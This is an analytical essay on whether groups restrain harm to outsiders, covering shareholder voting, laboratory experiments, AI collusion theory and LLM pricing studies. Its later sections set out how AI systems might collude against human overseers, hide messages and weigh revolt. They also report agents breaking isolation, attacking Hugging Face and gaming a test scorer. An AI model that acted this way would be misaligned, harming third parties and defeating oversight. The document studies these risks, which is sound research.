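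American shareholders have had few chances to vote on such matters. In 1951 a federal court allowed the bus company Greyhound to keep a proposal to desegregate its buses off the shareholders' ballot. Three years later the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, let companies exclude proposals about their "ordinary business". In the late 1970s it made an exception for matters of significant policy, but companies and shareholders still went to court over its limits. In 2015 Walmart won a case against Trinity Church, an investor that wanted shareholders to vote on whether the board should oversee the sale of especially dangerous products, such as the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings.

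Most investors also no longer cast their own votes. When Friedman wrote his article, households owned 80% of American listed shares and institutions 16%. By 2017, Hart and Zingales report, households owned 27% and institutions 60%. Many managers who vote those shares believe they have a legal duty to seek the highest financial return, so a saver's concern for the neighbours may never affect the vote. Hart and Zingales propose that funds ask their investors how to vote, or that investors choose funds that promise to vote in a certain way.

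In 2020, Broccardo and colleagues described shareholder campaigns on social issues as relatively rare. They noted that such campaigns can't succeed at Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, or at Koch Industries, which has no public shareholders. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales later reported a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social questions, some of it for changes that might lower a company's market value. But owners can also vote for an environmental proposal for financial reasons. Some expect it to spare the company lawsuits or a loss of customers, and diversified owners may expect it to protect their other shares.

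## Laboratory experiments in which groups can harm a third party

In the shareholder models, each owner gives a stranger's loss a fixed weight, and the voting rule only determines whose weight counts. Real people might care less about the stranger once they decide together. To test this, economists and psychologists bring people who don't know one another into a laboratory, let some of them earn money at someone else's expense, and vary how they decide.

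People may have fewer scruples about harming a third party when a partner shares the blame, or when the partner also profits, because the harm then seems like a favour to the partner. Talking can weaken or strengthen these scruples, since partners may help each other forget the victim or raise moral objections.

### A firm that can pay to do less harm

Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010), in *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics*, compared firms that one person runs with firms that decide jointly. Their draft, *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics* (2007), describes the core of the experiment. They divided 192 students in Strasbourg into 64 groups of three. Two members of each group, the insiders, ran an imaginary firm, while the third had no say. The insiders chose a plan y, a whole number from 0 to 10, which was the firm's spending in euros on reducing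 harm. The plan gave

each insider: 5 − y/2

the outsider: 1.2 × min(y, 6) − 6

Under plan 0, each insider gained €5 and the outsider lost €6. Under plan 5, each insider gained €2.50 and the outsider lost nothing. Plan 6 gave the three players the largest combined payoff. Everyone started with €7, so nobody could end up in debt.

In the consensus firms, both insiders proposed plans until their proposals matched. In the other firms, one insider, the boss, chose the plan, and the other could only accept it or quit. If either insider quit in either kind of firm, production stopped and all three people gained nothing. Every insider therefore had a veto, and the two kinds of firm differed only in who could shape the plan. In half of the firms of each kind, the insiders could also send each other typed messages.

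| Kind of firm | Outsider's average loss | Average profit each insider gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, no messages | €4.28 | €0.87 |
| Boss, no messages | €3.90 | €0.91 |
| Consensus, messages | €4.80 | €0.50 |
| Boss, messages | €2.33 | €1.84 |

Without messages, firms with a boss and firms run by consensus treated outsiders about equally badly. With messages, the firms with a boss did about half as much harm as the consensus firms. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou had predicted this difference, but each average covers only 16 firms, and a test across all four combinations of firm type and messaging found no significant difference.

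They think that a subordinate who can't speak blames the boss for the plan, while one who can argue feels partly responsible for it. The same messages did not help outsiders in the consensus firms. Thirteen of those sixteen pairs wrote to each other, and only one conversation contained consistent arguments for the outsider. In six of the thirteen pairs, the partners bonded, meaning that they called themselves "we" and did not distinguish between their interests. All six pairs chose plan 0, compared with two of the other seven. The friendly tone may have resulted from the agreement rather than caused it, since two people who both want plan 0 have little to argue about.

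When the insiders of a consensus firm could not send each other messages, bargaining worked against the outsider. If they opened with different plans, the insider who was more generous to the outsider closed about 70% of the gap on average, and the other closed only 30%. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou suggest that the more generous insider can give way and tell himself that the other one insisted. This pattern weakened when the insiders could write to each other, perhaps because someone who has argued for the outsider finds it harder to back down.

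The published version adds a third kind of firm, which carried out the average of the two insiders' proposals. If one insider proposed plan 6 and the other plan 0, the firm carried out plan 3, and the outsider lost €2.40. These firms treated outsiders better than the consensus firms and the firms with a boss did. In a consensus firm, the more generous insider had to persuade the other, and on average conceded more than the other did.

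### Voting on a charity's money

Since the insiders in Strasbourg always had a veto, that experiment can't show what a veto does by itself. *The impact of voting rules and communication in groups on the violation of norms* (2018) reports an experiment in Germany that varied the voting rule. Pairs of participants voted on whether to take money set aside for SOS Children's Villages, a charity. Under the unanimity rule, the pair got the money only if both voted to take it. Under what the researchers call the majority rule, a split vote gave the pair an even chance of getting it. Other participants decided alone.

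People voted to take the money most often under the unanimity rule. The difference was large enough that pairs with vetoes also took it more often than pairs without them. People who decided alone voted to take it about as often as those under the majority rule.

The veto had to overcome a considerable handicap to produce this result. Suppose a share v of participants votes to take the money, and partners vote independently. Under the majority rule, the chance that a pair takes it is

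v² + v(1 − v) = v

Under the majority rule, the charity loses money when both members of a pair vote to take it, and in half of the split votes. Under the unanimity rule, it loses money only when both vote to take it, which has a probability of v², where v is the share of participants who vote to take the money. If that share is half under the majority rule, it must exceed 71% under the unanimity rule for the charity to lose more often.

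The researchers explain the change with a model of guilt. A participant counts her own gain as 1, her partner's as p and the charity's loss as d for every unit of money. Taking the money also costs her an amount of guilt t, which varies from person to person. If she decides alone, she takes it when

t < 1 − d

Under the unanimity rule, the charity loses twice as much, because both partners take a share. But her partner could have prevented the loss, and this removes a fraction l of her guilt. She now votes to take the money when

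t < (1 + p − 2d)/(1 − l)

Suppose p is 0.2 and d is 0.5. Alone, she takes the money if her guilt is below 0.5. If she decides with a partner whose veto relieves none of her guilt, the limit falls to 0.2, which makes her more careful. If the veto relieves more than 60% of her guilt, she is more willing to take the money than when alone. The veto also protects her from embarrassment. The pair takes the money only if both partners want it, so she never has to face a partner who voted against taking it.

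Some participants let their partners talk to them in a chat window before the vote. Partners who had chatted voted the same way more often, and the gap between the two rules shrank. Discussing the matter probably makes it harder to use a partner's veto as an excuse.

People may also dislike being the one who blocks a plan. The same paper cites an experiment by Anke Gerber and colleagues in which group members voted on whether to create an institution that would force them all to invest everything in a common project. More people voted for it under the unanimity rule, so reluctance to veto can also do good. But Sauermann (2014) had groups decide how much to contribute to a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Groups that decided by majority gave about as much as individuals, and groups that had to be unanimous gave significantly less. The other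 players lost the benefit of the missing contributions, though nobody in that game was a victim.

### Envy in a group of 49

More recent work at Linköping University in Sweden, which the economist Gustav Tinghög described in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, tested majority voting in larger groups. Participants chose between splitting money equally with a stranger, 40 each, and keeping 40 while the stranger got 50. In a second version, the generous choice gave participants 41, so refusing it cost them 1. When participants decided alone, 57% refused the stranger the larger sum, compared with 68% when groups voted by majority.

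The researchers also told some groups of 49 that one randomly chosen member's vote would decide. Refusals were then about midway between the other two figures, so being in a group seems to account for part of the increase and majority voting for the rest. The stranger lost only a possible gain, a milder harm than the loss in Strasbourg.

Tinghög's team had also considered the opposite possibility, that people would be more generous in large groups because a single vote rarely decides the outcome, so they can vote generously with little effect on their own expected payoff. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales used similar reasoning to argue that small shareholders would vote against pollution. In the Swedish experiments, voters were neither more generous nor more selfish than people who decided alone, but they were more envious. The shareholder model concerns people who want to prevent damage, so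 this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that people can also express envy when their vote is unlikely to decide the outcome.

### Trading a mouse's life

In the best-known experiment on shared decisions and harm, published by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, a mouse died, and if either refused, it lived, so each trader had a veto. Mice died more often than when people chose alone between money and a mouse's life.

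Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagmur Özdemir later reproduced the difference but disputed the explanation. The traders had faced the choice round after round, while the people who chose alone had faced it once. The researchers tested extra conditions that separated the two factors and concluded that repeated play, rather than trading with a partner, had weakened people's scruples. The mouse experiment is therefore weaker evidence about vetoes than the charity vote. The finding is still not reassuring for outsiders, because partners in a lasting coalition also make the same kind of choice many times.

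### Pairs who lie together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs who could cheat by cooperating. One player privately rolled a die and reported the result. The other saw this report, then privately rolled a die and reported a result too. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair repeated this 20 times. The study, run in Germany, had 20 pairs play each of seven versions of the game, for a total of 280 participants. Another 36 people each played both roles.

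Honest players would match about 16.7% of the time. The pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who played alone. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds.

The two roles gave a scrupulous player very different amounts of influence. If the first player is honest, the second can still invent a match every time. If the second player is honest, the first can only raise the value of the rare matches that occur by chance. The rules imply these average earnings:

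| First player | Second player | Earnings of each per round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | €0.58 |
| Always reports 6 | Honest | €1.00 |
| Honest | Always reports a match | €3.50 |
| Always reports 6 | Always reports a match | €6.00 |

The pairs earned €4.28 each. An honest second player almost has a veto, but using it costs him and his partner several euros each per round.

Weisel and Shalvi changed the payoffs to separate the effect of shared profit from that of greed. When the second player earned a fixed €1 whatever he reported, the number of matches fell from 16.3 to 8.3 out of 20. That was still more than twice what honest players would report, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. When the first player earned the fixed €1 instead, the number fell by a similar amount, even though the second player could gain as much by lying as before. He evidently found it easier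 to lie when his partner profited too.

The players also copied each other. Five of the first players reported a 6 in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match in every round. In the other fifteen pairs, only five second players reported a match every time. By always reporting a 6, a first player in effect showed his partner, without a written message, that he was willing to lie.

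Weisel and Shalvi repeated parts of the study with 236 people in the United Kingdom and got similar results. Doubling the payoffs made no difference. Adding £2 to every payoff, including the payoff for numbers that didn't match, seemed to reduce the lying somewhat, though the evidence was weak.

### When insiders know whom they hurt

The dice players' lies took money only from the research budget, which few people worry about harming. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the dice study with many others in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. It covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 tasks. People lied together more when their lies did not harm third parties. Writing about the results in *Scientific American*, Leib advises managers to draw attention to the people whom dishonesty harms.

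Leib and colleagues' figures may be less reliable because they combine 21 tasks. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty, arguing that even studies with the same simple design, such as reporting a private coin flip, can be too different to combine. Pairs who could hurt someone may also have differed from other pairs in ways that had nothing to do with the victim.

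Some experiments isolate the effect of harming an outsider by adding a victim to an otherwise identical game. In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) placed insiders in a social dilemma, where the group does best if everyone cooperates but each member gains by not cooperating. Many people cooperate in such games if they expect the others to do so. When cooperation harmed an outsider, the insiders cooperated significantly less. Engel and Zhurakhovska tested several explanations, including a dislike of unequal payoffs and a wish for the largest total, and found that only an aversion to guilt fitted the results. The guilt was strongest when the insiders made themselves richer at the outsider's expense.

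Engel and Zhurakhovska compare the insiders to companies that fix prices. The insiders did not draw closer together when an outsider would gain from their quarrel, although *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) explains that some sociological theories predict they might. In a later experiment, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), harm to a passive third party mainly reduced cooperation among women prone to guilt. Without a victim, men and women cooperated equally.

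These results seem to contradict the charity vote, where a veto made people less scrupulous. One difference is how refusing to harm the third party affects a participant's earnings. In a social dilemma, a player who refuses to cooperate usually earns more, whatever the other player does, so guilt and self-interest favour the same choice. In the charity vote, a participant who refuses gives up money for herself and her partner.

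### What one objector can stop

A member with scruples can veto any new plan that harms outsiders, but the insiders in the experimental firms seldom did. None of the 64 insiders in the consensus firms quit. A member quit in only two of the 32 firms with a boss, and both of those firms allowed messages.

The payoffs in Strasbourg help explain why. Suppose an insider gives the outsider's loss a weight w compared with his own money, and ignores his partner's. Each extra euro that the firm spends on reducing harm costs him €0.50 and saves the outsider €1.20, up to plan 6. He wants plan 6 if w is above 5/12, or about 0.42. But if his partner insists on plan y, he can choose only between that plan and no production, and he should quit if

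w × (6 − 1.2y) > 5 − y/2

At plan 0 this requires w to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. An insider with a weight of 0.6 would much prefer plan 6, but he should accept plan 0 if his partner won't move from it. Even an insider who cares as much about the outsider as about himself should accept plan 2, which gives him €4 and costs the outsider €3.60. If he also cares about his partner, he has another reason not to quit.

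A stubborn partner can therefore get a scrupulous member to consent to a good deal of harm, as long as refusal is expensive. The scrupulous member could threaten to quit and hope that the partner gives way, but in the consensus firms without messages, the more generous partner usually gave way.

Adding members to a group raises the chance that one of them objects, but each may also feel less responsible. *The impact of voting rules and communication in groups on the violation of norms* cites a model by Rothenhäusler and colleagues in which people become more willing to vote for an immoral outcome as the number of votes it requires goes up. A voter's choice matters only if enough others have voted the same way, so she can tell herself that they are responsible too. If this is right, calculations that treat each new member as an independent chance of a veto will overestimate how well large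 coalitions protect outsiders. The German experiment supports the idea, but it used only pairs, so it does not show how far the idea extends to larger groups.

The laboratory may also make people behave worse than they would elsewhere. Participants in Strasbourg earned an average of €13.37 for about half an hour, and no outsider could lose more than €6. Some people who would take a few euros from a stranger would presumably refuse to ruin him. Leib and colleagues found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. But they also found more when financial incentives were high, and a cartel or a colonial company offers its members far more than a few euros.

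The participants were also strangers who expected no further dealings with one another. Colleagues who have worked together for years have stronger loyalties, which could silence an objector. They also have reputations to protect, and an objector has more time to win over the others.

Most of these experiments also did not allow side payments. The insiders in Strasbourg always divided the profit equally, so a partner who wanted plan 0 could not buy an objector's consent with a larger share. The mouse traders, by contrast, bargained over how to divide the €20, so a seller who felt uneasy about the mouse could hold out for more money.

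## AI systems with different goals

Many participants in the laboratory experiments felt guilty about hurting a stranger, which limited the harm they did. An AI system might have no such feelings, so some researchers look to bargaining and rivalry to restrain it instead. A single AI might act moderately because it has to compromise among its many goals, and separate AI systems with different goals might keep watch on each other, but in both cases people could end up as outsiders.

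### One agent, many goals

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks a single AI might work like a coalition. He had earlier argued that AI systems will make their goals more systematic as they become more intelligent, until they care only about producing as much as possible of one simple thing. *Coalitional agency* gives a reason they might not get that far. Agents usually protect their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal won't want to return to it. But they can't just freeze their goals, since the ideas behind them may turn out to be wrong. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul into heaven and later concludes that souls don't exist. He could drop the goal or adapt it, for example by trying to avoid torture while he is alive.

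Ngo treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. The wish for tidy goals is one of these sub-agents, and it bargains with the others. Training and other outside pressures strengthen some sub-agents and weaken others, but they don't determine the outcome on their own. On this view, an AI becomes a single-minded maximiser only if the wish for tidy goals overpowers all the others.

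Ngo calls the idea speculative and lists its weak points. Researchers still debate whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, let alone whether the goals inside them do. Developers may change a system's goals in training without its consent. Nothing outside the agent enforces a bargain between its goals, so a later version that knows more may want to break an earlier version's promises. Ngo suggests it might keep them anyway, because an agent that breaks its past commitments can expect its future self to do the same.

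He also doubts that such bargaining would produce the weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and they merge into one agent that maximises

W = w<sub>A</sub>a + w<sub>B</sub>b, with a + b = 1

where a and b are their shares of the cake. Whoever has the larger weight gets all of it. With equal weights the merged agent is indifferent, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to either of them. They could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would then want to go back on the deal.

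Critics replied that most agents value each extra slice less than the one before. For example, if satisfaction grows with the square root of the share, giving both agents equal weight leads to an equal split. Ngo answered that either agent could still gain by lying during the bargaining. He prefers procedures that reward honesty, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

These procedures protect Alice and Bob from each other, but they don't protect someone whose cake the pair has stolen. Sub-agents with different goals that all need money or computing power could similarly agree to take it from people. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* admired the Persian and Roman empires for letting their subjects keep their religions, but added in a footnote, "if you surrendered!" The same commenter conceded that such a coalition might respect human values no more than people respect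 the values of ants.

People would be safer if one of the sub-agents cared about them. Ngo suggests that such a sub-agent could gain influence by being able to warn people about the others, even if it never did.

### Many systems that watch one another

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doesn't think people need to trust any single AI. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes arranging AI systems like the departments of a large organisation. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out the steps, and others would report on spending and progress.

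An obvious danger is that the systems collude against the people they advise. Around 1990 Drexler described an answer to Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, who urged him to publish it. A full version appeared much later in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues there that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers can choose the conditions:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
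|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one refuses to join | The plot can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different, or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Few, limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

The vitamin cartel had few members with similar businesses, and they exchanged sales figures every month, yet one confession was enough to bring it down. Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to prefer the conditions on the right, because varied critics find more mistakes and fixed models that treat each problem afresh give more stable results.

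If a plot fails unless every AI system joins, any one of them can stop it. Suppose twenty critics examine a plan with a hidden flaw, and each would conceal the flaw with probability 0.9. People learn about the flaw unless all twenty conceal it, so the need for unanimity helps outsiders in this case. The probability that all twenty conceal it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies that always decide alike.

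Others also hope that variety will help. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes research concluding that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that varied AI systems could balance and correct one another. Drexler's argument, however, is about systems whose builders control what each one knows and which others it can contact. It applies less clearly to systems that act for different companies, remember past dealings and can write to each other freely.

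### Rivals who bargain with each other

Thane Ruthenis doubts that hostility between strong AI systems would protect people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes three ways in which very intelligent systems might conspire even while people supervise them. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and keep to a deal they had never discussed, much as two criminals who know each other well can give matching alibis. They might inspect each other's code and plan to hand everything to a successor they build together, whose goals would be a weighted sum of their own. Or they might hide messages in ordinary text. People couldn't take part in any of these arrangements, and the systems would have no reason to include a partner who would want a share.

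Ruthenis finds all this plausible but unnecessary. He writes that oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population, and that colonisers from rival nations have combined to enslave the same tribes. He thinks this happens because the strong communicate with each other far more easily than with the weak, so they go through more rounds of negotiation and can protect their own interests in each one.

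He imagines a tribe that tries to play two industrial nations off against each other by offering to help one trap the other. The two nations meet many times on other business before the tribe next meets its chosen partner. To score a point, the partner hints to its rival that the tribe dislikes it. The rival works out the plan and makes the partner a better offer than the tribe could. To use invented numbers, suppose the tribe's help is worth 10 to the partner and the rival would lose 20 in the trap. The rival can then pay the partner anything between 10 and 20 to be left alone, and both nations can recover the money from the tribe's land.

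The first commenter on Ruthenis's post disputed its history. He wrote that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other and cooperated very little, and that tribes picked sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, and he thought their choice of allies probably mattered. The history of Banda partly supports both views, since the Dutch and English companies fought each other in the region before their governments made them share the spices. Conquerors may not need to cooperate, since Spaniards fought each other in Mexico and Peru while conquering both.

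### Whether people could keep superintelligent systems apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, raised a more general objection with Drexler. If twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he thought it rash to expect that people could stop them from doing so. Drexler replied that this worry had led people to dismiss promising approaches, and that dismissing them required something like a theorem.

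Yudkowsky conceded that no proof was likely, and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate. He accepted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked how anyone could use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks can still excel at engineering, planning and mock attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences before a hostile system appeared.

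Yudkowsky thought people would be much safer with a single AI that works on one technical problem, and an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds, than with AIs that have to catch each other lying. He didn't expect either design to work, but AIs that check each other must think about deception all the time, and he would rather no AI did so.

Part of the disagreement is about what the systems could gain by cooperating. Suppose control of the future is worth 1 to whoever has it and 0 to everyone else. If people stay in control, two AI systems with unrelated goals both get 0. If the systems take over and toss a coin for control, each expects 1/2. Taking over together would gain them nothing only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that each disliked the other's winning as much as it valued its own.

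But people can bid for an ally too. Let p be the chance that a joint revolt succeeds, q the chance that one system then gets the better of its partner, and h the value of what people offer it to stay loyal. It joins the revolt if

p × q > h

If p = 0.9 and the system has an even chance of beating its partner, people would have to offer it at least 0.45. If it expects its partner to betray it and win four times out of five, 0.18 is enough. The weaker of two allied systems should therefore accept a smaller offer, as long as it believes people will keep their promise.

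### Why some systems might side with people

A system might also stay loyal because it cares about people to some degree. The commenter who disputed Ruthenis's history argued that partly aligned systems would naturally gather around the interests of humanity, while the misaligned ones would form a rival coalition of convenience. He compared the two groups to the democracies and the Axis powers in the Second World War. Ruthenis granted that this was a stronger argument than the one he had set out to refute. The argument depends on developers at least partly succeeding in giving some AI systems good goals.

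Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks people could be safe even among systems that don't share their values. Someone could hire an AI whose only goal is to get paperclips and pay it a wage to spend on them, which would leave both better off. If AI systems could own property and sell their labour, a more capable one would simply earn more. People would live on their capital and on welfare payments.

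In Barnett's account, AI systems would have several reasons not to seize that capital. A revolt may fail, and the risk of exposure grows with every ally it needs. War destroys wealth that trade would preserve. AI systems also become obsolete, so they might not want to start a custom of robbing the old and weak.

How well lawful gains deter an AI system from revolting depends on how much more it could gain by revolt and how likely the revolt is to succeed. Suppose a system can lawfully earn a tenth of the world's resources, while a revolt with one partner would give it half if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the system values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should revolt when the chance of success is above 0.2. If their value to it grows only with the square root of the quantity, the chance has to exceed about 0.45. Either way, people become less safe as AI systems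 grow stronger, unless the systems also gain more from peace.

Coordination may also be harder for AI systems than Ruthenis assumes. They may have no explicit goals to add together. Reading another system's code might reveal as little about its intentions as a brain scan reveals about a person's. Systems with similar training might reason alike, but people with similar brains and upbringings still fail to cooperate. The systems might, however, jointly build a successor whose goals were a compromise, which people can't do except perhaps by raising children.

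### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provides some experimental evidence on whether AI systems with opposed interests find a common one. Two competing firms each had their own agent, run by OpenAI's GPT-4, to set their prices. Each agent was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told that the competitor was a machine. In each of 300 periods, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and its own sales.

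The firms sold similar goods that cost 1 to make. Leaving out the currency scale, which the experiment varied, firm 1 sold

q<sub>1</sub> = 100 × e<sup>4(2 − p<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (1 + e<sup>4(2 − p<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>4(2 − p<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two prices. If each firm does the best it can in a single period, given the other's price, both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The formula gives these results when both firms keep to the same price:

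| Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' loss compared with a price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.79 | 32.5 | 28 |
| 1.92 | 33.75 | 38 |

The agents quickly settled on prices above 1.47, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Instructions that repeated that profit came first led to prices near the monopoly level and sometimes higher. Instructions that mentioned that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, but average profit was only 27.2, probably because the firms didn't always charge the same price.

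At a shared price of 1.79, a firm that cuts its price to 1.61 earns about 36 in that period instead of 32.5. But if its competitor then cuts its price back to 1.47, both earn 22.3 in each period the price war lasts. Each firm therefore has something like a veto over the high prices, though it would earn less overall by using it, while a buyer can only decline to buy.

The agents' written plans suggest that they took this into account. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own plan.

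OPEC and the vitamin producers needed meetings and audits to reach a similar result. The simulated firms didn't need them, partly because each saw every price its competitor charged. The experiment also had only two firms, far fewer than Drexler would want. When the two agents received different instructions, the one with the stronger emphasis on profit charged less than it did against an agent with the same instructions, but prices stayed above the competitive level. A 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

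*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) warns that simulated collusion may not survive realistic conditions. Much of the earlier evidence came from agents that needed about 1.5 million rounds of trial and error to learn to collude. Language models don't need such training, but a real market has more sellers, changing costs and customers who shop around. Airlines have already begun to use generative AI pricing tools, and Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among them. They also quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

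If competing sellers all use the same model, Drexler's condition of diversity is not met from the start. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse how two sellers who rely on one pre-trained model may end up colluding through it. Agents can also divide a market instead of raising prices together. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products and chose how much of each to sell divided the products between them.

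Different models may also cooperate if they expect to think alike. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven advanced models in simple strategic games. The models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. This gives some support to Ruthenis's point about similar reasoning. But the model families also differed widely, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, which fits Drexler's view better.

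An AI agent can refuse to harm outsiders. In an early trial by Fish and colleagues, with only one firm in the market, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 broke off two of its three runs, writing in one refusal that its advice might take advantage of consumers. Such refusals may not be reliable, though. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (2026), Zeng and Rudzicz had language models play a game of bluffing and a game about managing a shared resource. They offered some players a secret way to collude, and described it as unfair and harmful to the others. The agents still used it when it gave them an advantage.

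### Strong models against weak ones

Ruthenis's argument is about strong and weak parties, while the pricing agents were evenly matched. Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the negotiators in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models and up to ten agents per game. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or chose which projects to fund from a common budget.

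More capable models increased the group's total gain but also took more of it from weaker models. Among the best current models, play changed from fair to exploitative as capability rose. Unequal ability caused fewer problems in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Giving a model more time to think did not reliably help it in negotiations.

The weaker models in these games took part in the negotiations, which Ruthenis expects people to be left out of, and they still did worse. But people, unlike these models, have laws, property and the power to switch a system off. The games had no outsiders, so they can't show whether strong systems would join forces against the weak. They do suggest that an ordinary person who negotiates with a much more capable AI should not expect an even split.

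### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

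The agents shared an interest in how the test would score them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary describes their efforts over several days to get the scorer to accept results they hadn't earned. One agent's high score presumably didn't lower another's, so they had little reason to conflict. The harm to Hugging Face did not count towards any agent's score.

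Agents from one developer are a weak test of whether different goals restrain a group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that one internal research model, with reduced safeguards, was primarily responsible for the attack. Copies of a single model with similar tasks have much the same aims, and they gain and lose together. The attack is better evidence about isolation, which Drexler counts among the conditions that hinder collusion. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate.

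The large number of agents on the board didn't protect Hugging Face either. About 500 of them took no part in the attack, but it didn't need them, so they couldn't stop it just by staying out. Drexler's proposal needs critics who can stop a plan by reporting it. A closer test of the proposal would put models from several developers in the same position and reward some of them for exposing the others.

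## Proposals to protect outsiders

Hugging Face and OpenAI are subject to the same courts, so the victim of the July attack could take its complaint to them, but the people of the Banda Islands had no such court. Philosophers have long asked what the strong owe people in the islanders' position, and whether agreements between self-interested parties can protect them.

### Creatures too weak to resist

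In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that rules of justice exist because they are useful and lapse when they stop being useful. People would not claim property if everything were as plentiful as air, and they do not expect a shipwrecked sailor to respect it. Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures who live among people but are too weak ever to make them "feel the effects of their resentment". The "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply, so the creatures would have to hand over whatever people wanted unless compassion held people back.

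Hume thinks that people stand in this relation to animals. He says that Europeans' superiority over the Indians "tempted" them to imagine the same relation there, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "tempted" suggests that he thought they were wrong. But Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume drops the subject, so it is hard to know how he would have shown that the conquest was unjust as well as inhumane. Hume's third example is women. He thinks men could keep them in subjection if they stayed united, but that women usually "break the confederacy" by winning men over. In that case, women are protected because the men's coalition can't hold together.

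Sugden defends Hume against the charge that his theory abandons the weak. Hume thought that parents must care for their children and that the rich must share with the destitute, and Sugden sees no sign that Hume considered these duties less strict than paying a debt. But because Hume bases them on sympathy, and justice on mutual advantage, these duties protect outsiders only from people who feel sympathy for them.

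Theories that base morality on mutual advantage alone have more trouble protecting outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that each party must be able to contribute to the agreement or at least threaten to disrupt it, which may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. The philosopher David Gauthier, who built a moral theory on mutual advantage, accepted much of this. Sugden quotes his remark that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

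### Counting gains from before the theft

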